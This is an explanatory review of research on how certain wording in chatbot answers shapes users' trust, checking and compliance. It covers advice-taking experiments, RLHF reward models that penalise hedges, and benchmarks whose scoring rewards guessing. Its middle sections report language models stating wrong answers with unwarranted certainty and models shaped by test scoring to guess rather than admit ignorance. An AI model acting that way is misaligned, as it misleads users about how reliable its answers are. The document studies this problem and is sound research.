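# How confident wording in AI answers affects trust, checking and compliance

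## Why people believe advisers who sound certain

A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, is a computer system that learns from text and answers in ordinary language. People at work now ask chatbots many questions that they used to ask a colleague. Two answers can make the same claim and differ only in how sure they sound. Psychologists studied how that difference affects listeners long before chatbots existed, using financial advisers, eyewitnesses and forecasters.

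Suppose a payroll clerk asks a chatbot whether the firm owes holiday pay to someone who left mid-month. The chatbot could answer, "The firm owes nothing for an unfinished month." It could add "definitely", or begin with "I'm not sure, but". Suppose also that the firm does owe the money.

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as "definitely" or "I think". Markers that signal doubt, such as "might" or "I'm not sure, but", are hedges. Boosters strengthen a claim, and boosters that mark the top of the scale, such as "completely", are maximizers. The clerk's sentence has neither a hedge nor a booster, so it is a plain assertion. Readers usually take plain assertions as confident, so confident phrasing includes them as well as claims with boosters.

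Everyday talk of "trusting AI" confuses belief, trust, scrutiny and compliance. The clerk believes the chatbot's claim if she thinks it is true. She trusts the chatbot if she expects it to be right in general and will ask it again. Scrutiny is the effort she makes to find errors, which researchers measure by the errors a reader flags or the outside checks a reader runs. Compliance is doing or answering what the system recommends, whether or not she is convinced. A clerk with forty cases to close by five o'clock can withhold the pay even though she doubts the answer. Another can fully believe the answer and still look up the rule because her manager insists on it.

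Reliance means using the system's answer in one's own decision, and it becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it. The clerk would show this bias if she followed the chatbot with the staff handbook open in front of her at the paragraph that contradicts it.

### Weighing advice and deferring to it

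Researchers who study advice often ask people for a number, show them an adviser's number, and let them revise. They then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

If a manager expects a job to take 40 days, hears 60 from an adviser and settles on 50, the weight on the advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the manager stayed at 40 and 1 if the manager moved to 60.

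Someone who weighs advice treats it as one piece of evidence alongside their own, and should give it less weight as their own evidence improves. A manager who has run the same job five times, for example, should move less towards the advice than a newcomer. Someone who defers replaces their own judgement with the adviser's and adopts the advice in full, whatever they knew beforehand. Perceived authority is the standing a reader gives a source when they defer to it in this way. A single weight of 1, meaning the person adopted the advice in full, does not prove deference, because a person who knows nothing about the matter does well to adopt a better informed estimate. To identify deference, researchers have to check whether the person's own evidence still affects how far they move.

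### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser is better informed. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. Each student read two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably accurate estimates. The other leaned the same way on every stock but more strongly, giving 80% instead of 65%, for example, so both picked the right direction equally often. The students still tended to prefer the extreme adviser and think them more knowledgeable. In the third experiment, they also thought the extreme adviser had been right more often. Two thirds of the participants would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's release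 on the experiments, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

Another possible explanation is that the students judged the advisers stock by stock. When a stock did rise, "80%" looked closer to the truth than "65%", and the advisers were right on 18 of 24 stocks, so the bolder adviser could seem more accurate most of the time. Price and Stone raised a version of this objection, suggesting that the extreme judgements may simply have been easier to tell apart. The students also made no forecasts of their own and seem to have had no money at stake, so they had little reason to study the record.

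*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with money at stake. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each partner had a composite picture of the suspect that the other could not see. On the key trials, one partner's picture closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none of them. The partners had two minutes to talk before choosing. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

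Partners with the good picture determined the decision on 61% of trials, compared with 32% for those with the poor one. In a trial run without discussion, people who saw the poor pictures chose the right face only 7% of the time. After talking to a better informed partner, they chose it 60% of the time.

The second experiment replaced faces with geometric shapes, which 82 participants had to match for size. Partners with strong evidence now prevailed on 86% of trials and partners with weak evidence on 8%. The 86% somewhat overstates the effect, since there were only two options and people with weak evidence picked the right shape about half the time on their own. The 8% is more informative because it means that people with good evidence almost never gave way, so these participants were weighing what their partners told them and not simply deferring.

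The third experiment is the most relevant to written advice. Pulford and colleagues had 39 pairs do the shapes task, some face to face and others by instant messaging from separate rooms. The channel made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected the messaging pairs to do worse because they couldn't see or hear each other. Overall, the better informed partner prevailed on 85% of trials. Many exchanges were only a few words long. Proposing an answer first seems to have mattered a lot. Partners with strong evidence did so on 73% of trials, and people who often proposed first also persuaded more often, even when their evidence was weak. A chatbot usually proposes an answer within seconds, before the user has settled on one, though none of these experiments involved a machine.

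Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence that people held and let confidence follow from it. This made the setting realistic, but it is unclear how much of the persuasion came from sounding sure and how much from the reasons people gave, especially with faces, where they compared ears and eyebrows at length. The third experiment also gave one sign that trusting confident people can mislead, as participants with more dominant personalities won more often when their evidence was weak.

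### When a certain tone is good evidence

These participants earned money by following the more confident partner, so the habit is hardly foolish. Whether it helps depends on how often an adviser sounds certain when right and how often when wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an adviser's certainty should change our belief in the advice.

Take an adviser who is right 70% of the time, and who sounds certain in 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 70 are right and 56 of those sound certain. Of the 30 wrong answers, 9 sound certain. A listener who hears certainty is therefore hearing one of 65 answers, of which 56 are right:

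P(right | certain) = (0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.86

The certain tone raises the listener's estimate that the answer is right from 70% to 86%. Hesitation changes the estimate more in this case, lowering it from 70% to 40%, because the adviser hesitates over 14 right answers and 21 wrong ones.

A second adviser is also right 70% of the time but sounds certain in 95% of both right and wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, this adviser sounds certain in 66.5 of the 70 right ones and 28.5 of the 30 wrong ones. Certain answers are therefore right 70% of the time (66.5 ÷ 95), the same rate as for all answers, so the listener learns nothing from the tone. A reader whose chatbot words its wrong answers as firmly as its right ones is in much the same position. A listener who carries over habits from the first adviser will trust the second too much, expecting about 14 in every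 100 certain answers to be wrong when 30 are.

Whether people believe a confident adviser also depends on the adviser's motive. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the heuristic as a theory before anyone had fully tested it, limited it to people who share an interest in finding the right answer. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises a customer that a car will last five more years. The dealer probably does know more than the customer, but the customer discounts the confidence because the dealer gains from the sale. Someone reading a chatbot's answer sees no salesman, so they probably have less reason to suspect such a motive.

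### Advisers with a visible record

The difference between the two advisers in the example is close to what psychologists call calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Under the definition in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), someone who is 80% sure should be right roughly 80% of the time. Researchers who study witnesses use the word more loosely, to mean being confident when right and unconfident when wrong.

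Adults consider whether people's confidence matches their accuracy when they can see both. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues gave people testimony from a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people at first found the confident witness more credible, but judged the unconfident one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

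In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) ran two experiments in which people chose between opposing accident witnesses. People favoured the witness whose confidence had matched the facts, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. The researchers proposed that listeners start from a "presumption of calibration", meaning that they assume a confident source has grounds for confidence until they see evidence against it. The ability to judge calibration seems to come with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six used an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults used the match between them.

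These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, whose students also saw a record and still preferred the overconfident adviser. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the results differed because of how easily people could judge the record, and ran two studies to test this.

In the first experiment, 184 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs, and better guesses earned more tickets in a prize draw. For each photograph, they made an estimate, read advice from an adviser who they knew had seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers invented four advisers, each either confident or unsure and either accurate or inaccurate. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their answers, and unsure ones 30%. On the first five photographs, accurate advisers were always right and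 inaccurate ones always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

When people could see advisers' track records, confidence made accurate advisers more credible and inaccurate ones less credible. On a five-point scale of credibility, accurate advisers scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure, while inaccurate advisers scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure. Advisers' influence depended on their accuracy, and confidence had no significant effect on it. The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

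The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out how the adviser had done. Some were told for free, some were never told, and some could buy the information before each photograph for one ticket. The most they could win on a photograph was two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser | Credibility, confident v. unsure | Weight of advice, confident v. unsure |
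|---|---|---|
| Free | 3.40 v. 3.62 (not significant) | 0.72 v. 0.63 (not significant) |
| None | 3.54 v. 3.20 | 0.93 v. 0.60 |
| For one ticket | no significant difference | 0.77 v. 0.54 |

Without feedback, participants could not tell whether the adviser was right, so accuracy made no difference to the adviser's credibility rating or influence. A weight of 0.93 means that people with a confident adviser gave up their own estimate almost entirely. They were more guarded in their ratings than in their behaviour. A confident and accurate adviser scored 4.41 for credibility when people could see the record, while confident advisers scored 3.54 when people could not. Yet the accurate adviser had about as much influence with the record (0.84) as without it (0.89). A questionnaire about trust would have missed most of the effect of confidence in this study.

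People also checked confident advisers less, though checking could have exposed the bad ones. Among people who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once when the adviser was unsure, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. Out of a possible five times, they bought it an average of 1.58 times with an unsure adviser and 0.63 times with a confident one. People who never bought feedback gave a weight of 0.83 to confident advisers and 0.42 to unsure ones. Among buyers, this difference disappeared, but the comparison between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence because participants chose whether to buy.

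None of this makes the participants irrational. "I am 95% confident" is information, not only a way of speaking, and the adviser really had seen a better picture. Most people would think it wasteful to spend a ticket checking someone who seems to know. But if the stated confidence is unfounded, a listener who does not check has no way to tell.

### Uncertain advice that people like

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found in 11 studies with 4,806 participants that advisers don't do best by leaving out all doubt, even if confidence wins influence. Most of the participants forecast the results of that day's basketball or baseball games after reading advice based on betting markets. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the forecast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*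 (2020) gives the wordings. Some advisers expressed low confidence by opening with "I am not sure, but I think". The forecast itself was either that the Chicago Cubs would win or that they had a 57 percent chance of winning.

People gave advisers lower ratings for saying they were "not sure", as the confidence heuristic predicts, but they did not rate advice lower for being uncertain. According to the passages quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), they rated "a 57% chance" above the flat prediction and were no less likely to follow uncertain advice in their own forecasts. When people chose between an adviser who made flat predictions and one who gave approximate chances, more than 80% chose the one who gave chances. The one exception was that people disliked being told a team would "probably" win, although they did not dislike "more likely to win".

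The same researchers later measured directly whether people act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023) reports 12 studies in which 17,615 participants made a forecast and saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. In most studies, they then chose which of the two forecasts would decide their bonus. Half or more of the participants also saw a range around the guess, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, with 45 as the best guess. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, though in several the difference was too small to rule out chance. The increase was small in the sports studies, about 3 percentage points. It was larger when people had to guess how 100 strangers had answered a survey. They chose the adviser's guess 35% of the time when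 it came alone and 41% of the time when it came with a range.

Much of that gain came from people whose own forecast fell outside the range. In the survey task, seeing a 95% range raised these people's use of the advice from 36% to 46%. The range did not help when people's forecasts fell inside it. In a study of COVID-19 deaths, people with forecasts inside the range moved less towards the model's figure than people who saw no range. People appear to have used the range to test their own guess.

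All this fits the confidence heuristic if we separate doubt about the world from doubt about oneself. An adviser who gives the Cubs a 57% chance seems to know the odds, while one who says "I am not sure" seems not to. A flat prediction before a baseball game may even count against the adviser, since fans know that no one can be certain of the result. The trouble with "probably" is harder to explain this way, but perhaps people hear it as "I don't know." Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, but the effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation itself looked certain.

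That condition matters for the payroll clerk, whose question already has an answer in the rules. An adviser who is 60% sure of a payroll rule is admitting a gap in knowledge, and a reader may take the figure to mean "I am not sure". Gaertig and Simmons's survey task is weak evidence against this, since those answers also existed already and the range still helped. But people don't expect an adviser to know how many of 100 strangers prefer cats to dogs, while the clerk does expect the chatbot to know the rule. Gaertig and Simmons also name medicine as a field where people may tolerate uncertainty less.

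## Why language models state wrong answers with certainty

The payroll clerk could use her chatbot's tone to judge its answers if it sounded less certain when it was wrong. But in 2023 the leading models rarely varied their tone unless someone asked them to. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 versions of the instructions, for a total of 125,244 queries.

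When the instructions simply asked for an answer, 5% of answers contained an epistemic marker, a phrase that signals certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the model to show how sure it was raised it to 65%. The models tended to express certainty (with boosters) more often than doubt (with hedges). Excluding the simplest instructions, 20% of answers contained a booster and 14% a hedge. Six of the nine models used significantly more boosters than hedges, though two of the smaller ones did the opposite.

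Answers with boosters, such as "I'm certain", were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for answers with hedges, such as "I'm not sure". Random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time, so the wording was somewhat informative. But boosters were more common than hedges, so about as many wrong answers were boosted as hedged, with each group making up about 9 in every 100 answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how readers respond to these markers by showing 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a booster or no marker, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it opened with a hedge. Since 95% of the answers to simple instructions had no marker, readers would have taken almost all of them as confident.

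Other groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw the full reply and learned whether it was right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When right answers always sounded certain and wrong ones always sounded doubtful, players chose correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers that sounded certain in the first 20 rounds. These players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% afterwards, even though tone again matched accuracy. Players who instead saw five right answers that sounded doubtful did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. False certainty seems to do more lasting damage than false doubt, though the groups were small. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude careless ones, which may have excluded some who ignored tone.

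### How ratings become a confident style

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's ratings, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhou and colleagues found that base models in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges (expressions of doubt) than boosters (expressions of certainty). The reverse was true of models that had gone through RLHF.

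RLHF begins with raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the answer the rater chose.

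The language model then writes answers to new questions and the reward model scores them, so no person has to read them. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that include "I'm not sure, but", the language model scores better by dropping the phrase, whether or not the answer is right. Raters may also find doubt easier to penalise than error, because anyone can spot a hedge but only a rater who knows the payroll rules can see that the clerk's answer is wrong.

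Zhou and colleagues tested whether raters penalise doubt by counting expressions of doubt (hedges) and certainty (boosters) in four public collections of rated texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. The researchers had expected raters to favour boosters, but boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The raters disliked doubt but did not particularly like displays of certainty, so training on their ratings would push a model towards plain assertions.

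A reward model trained on these collections favoured plain replies over hedged ones much more strongly than the raters did. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, boosted replies 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. If the formula above applies to this reward model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain one. Part of the contrast arises because the texts the raters compared differed in content as well as wording. Still, training may have turned the raters' mild dislike of hedging into a nearly consistent penalty.

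The counts don't show why raters rejected hedged texts. Hedged answers to the exam questions were wrong more often than boosted ones. If the same was true of the rated texts, raters who only wanted right answers would also have rejected hedged texts more often.

### Correcting the reward model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing only the stated confidence. They added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to answers from a standard test set for reward models. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that the test set marked as the worse of a pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward models scored the worse one higher much more often than before.

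They then tried two corrections. In one, they retrained the reward model on copies of good and bad answers with high and low confidence attached, so that it learned to prefer high confidence on the good answers and low confidence on the bad ones. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The system removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

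adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 2. An answer that scores 3 ends up with 3.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 2.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 1 ends up with 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. Stating high confidence now raises the final score only when the answer is better than average.

Leng and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. On a test of everyday knowledge, ordinary PPO training left Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with a gap of 0.17. Retraining the reward model cut the gap to 0.12 and adjusting the scores cut it to 0.05, while accuracy stayed at 76% or 77%. The corrections helped much less on maths problems that the model had to answer without showing its working. The model got about one in ten right, and the gap fell from 0.88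 to 0.80 at best.

Their figures don't all count against RLHF. On the everyday knowledge test, ordinary PPO training narrowed the same model's gap from 0.21, largely because the model got more answers right. Both corrections teach the model to match its confidence to how highly raters and reward models score an answer, without checking whether the answer is true. The researchers also tested only numerical scores, not wording, although the reward model that Zhou and colleagues examined had a similar bias against hedges.

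### Tests that reward guessing

A dislike of hedges can explain why a model leaves out "I think", but not why it answers a question when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, are bound to appear in the first stage of training. A model can learn spelling from repeated patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

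Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. But developers compare their models on public tests, and most of these score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave it no credit. The tenth allowed partial credit, but its marking scheme suggested that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

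Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes off a penalty for a wrong one, and gives nothing for "I don't know". If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, then:

expected score = p − penalty × (1 − p)

Answering raises the expected score when p, the chance of being right, is greater than penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). With a penalty of 3, p has to exceed 75%. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. With no penalty, the expected score is p, so guessing never scores worse than not answering, and even a randomly guessed birthday earns a point about once in 365 tries.

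OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three rows of this table apply the formula to the summary's figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
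| Points with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than the newer model, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 of a point per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 3 points, both models would have scored higher by leaving the whole test blank.

The scoring argument explains why models guess more fully than it explains why they sound certain. On a multiple-choice test, "I think it's B" can earn the same point as "It's B", so a model could guess at every question and still say so. Raters' dislike of hedges helps explain why models rarely did. OpenAI also acknowledges that tests don't directly cause hallucinations, but influence which models and methods developers choose.

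Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice and gave no answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right answers, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would have reason to leave it out.

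One proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when they are heavily penalized. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on the ordinary test because it declined to answer so often, but it overtook o4-mini when the questions stated the scoring. Some of its lower accuracy on the ordinary test was therefore due to caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

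### Certainty in other languages

Confident wording became a better guide to accuracy in some later models. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages to OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, with examples that prompted them to include a marker of certainty or uncertainty. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all its answers on the same exam, so strong wording was some sign that an answer was right. The Llama models were about equally accurate whichever kind of marker they used, so their wording was not a useful guide to accuracy.

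GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the habits of each language. It used strong markers in 80% of its Mandarin answers, 53% of its German ones and 42% of its English ones, while 59% of its Japanese answers contained hedges. A second experiment suggests that this hedging does not protect Japanese readers. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them the openings of AI answers in that language and in English. People relied on strongly worded openings 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges mean less in a language where speakers use them routinely.

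The researchers multiplied how often people rely on strongly worded answers by how often a model's strongly worded answers are wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives a 12% chance that someone relies on a wrong answer in Japanese and a 7% chance in English. These figures are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. They also cover only strongly worded answers, so they don't account for how often a model uses strong wording in each language.

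### Doubt that newer models can express but leave out

A model that can signal doubt may still not do so in an ordinary answer. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small program to rate other sentences in the same way. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer from a model would sound more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means the wording is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. They counted "I don't know" as zero confidence.

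| Model, on SimpleQA | Question only | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a confidence number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording was useless as a guide to whether it was right, and telling it to hedge hardly helped. Its confidence numbers were much more informative, so the model had some usable measure of doubt that its wording didn't express. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became informative on request, but its confidence numbers were useless. To find out how sure a model is, a user would therefore have to know which way of asking works for that model. GPT-5-mini's ordinary wording was fairly informative on SimpleQA but much less so on two other sets of questions, where it scored 0.54 and 0.57.

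These scores depend on how people interpret hedges, which varies. Tao and colleagues note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one reader and 70% to another. Training can still change how models express confidence. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each of 200 questions ten times, and used the agreement between its answers as a measure of its confidence. They then trained it on sentences that expressed the matching degree of doubt. Without being asked to hedge, the model improved its score from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of new questions and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

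## How sure people think a model is

Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5 could give a usable numerical estimate of its confidence, even though its ordinary wording did not show readers how confident it was. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

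OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, such as high school physics and world history. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered 336 short trivia questions. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text. The researchers used these probabilities as the model's confidence and never showed them to participants. If GPT-3.5 gave the letter C a probability of 46% and every other letter less, its answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

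In the main experiments, 122 people read the models' default explanations. Another 179 read explanations that the researchers had told the models to write as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each version came in three lengths: long, short, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the bare statements had about nine.

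### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of answers × difference between average confidence and share right)

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 payroll questions and gets 60 right. Its internal confidence is 90% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 50% on the other 50, of which 20 are right. Its confidence is 10 percentage points too high in both groups, so its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. A payroll clerk reads the same answers and is 90% confident in 80 of them and 70% confident in the other 20. In each of her groups, 60% are right, so her calibration error is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. The calibration gap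 is the difference between her error and the model's, or 0.16.

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well a person's confidence in those answers does. Both are scored with the measure Tao and colleagues applied to wording, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose the model assigns 90% and 60% to two right answers, and 70% and 30% to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher figure in three of the four possible pairs, so the model scores 0.75. If the clerk assigns 95% and 80% to the right answers, and 90% and 85% to the wrong ones, the right answer has the higher figure in only two of the four pairs. She scores 0.5, no better than guessing, so the discrimination gap is 0.25.

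A reader can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model got 60 of 100 answers right and a clerk gave each answer a 60% chance of being right, her calibration error would be zero, but she wouldn't know which 40 to check.

### How people judged the default answers

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
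| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination** (0.5 is chance) | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

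With default explanations, people's calibration error on the exam questions was at least about twice the model's, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. On trivia questions, the two errors differed by only 0.02. For all three models, people's confidence was much worse than the model's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so people had little idea which answers to doubt.

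Some of the overrating may come from how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. To get an even spread of model confidence, they included more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a wider sample of trivia but only 63% on the questions people saw, so a reader with a fair idea of its usual performance would have seemed to overrate it. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose readers had the largest calibration error, because its accuracy was 51% on the full set of exam questions and 50% on the selected ones.

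Familiarity with the subject did not seem to help. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a subject's questions right themselves scored 0.60 on discrimination and the others scored 0.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

On the exam questions, people also chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Following the model was reasonable for people who didn't know the subject.

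### Longer explanations, contradictions and sources

People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements, even though the answer was the same each time. The extra text did not help them find errors. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Both scores are lower than those for default explanations, probably because the researchers added "sure" and "not sure" regardless of whether the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality.

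Explanations and sources also affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity AI. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

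People who saw an explanation, sources or both felt more confident in their own final answers and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. An explanation meant to help people judge an answer can therefore lead them to scrutinize it less.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or with none. The contradictions arose naturally in the chatbots' text, so something else about those three questions may have made people rely less on the answers. Still, the result suggests that people pay attention to more than length. Readers can spot a contradiction from the text alone, but the clerk can't tell that a consistent account of holiday pay is false unless she knows the rule or opens a source.

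### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

For all three models, people gave "not sure" explanations lower probabilities than "somewhat sure" ones, and "somewhat sure" explanations lower probabilities than "sure" ones. Tone doesn't account for all of this difference, because a model that has to explain its doubt also gives different reasons. For example, one exam question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The right answer is velocity, but GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation was that the velocities might differ, and it ended by naming another option as correct.

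A further experiment with 81 people came closer to isolating the effect of wording. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or very sure, but kept most of the reasoning. The results were similar.

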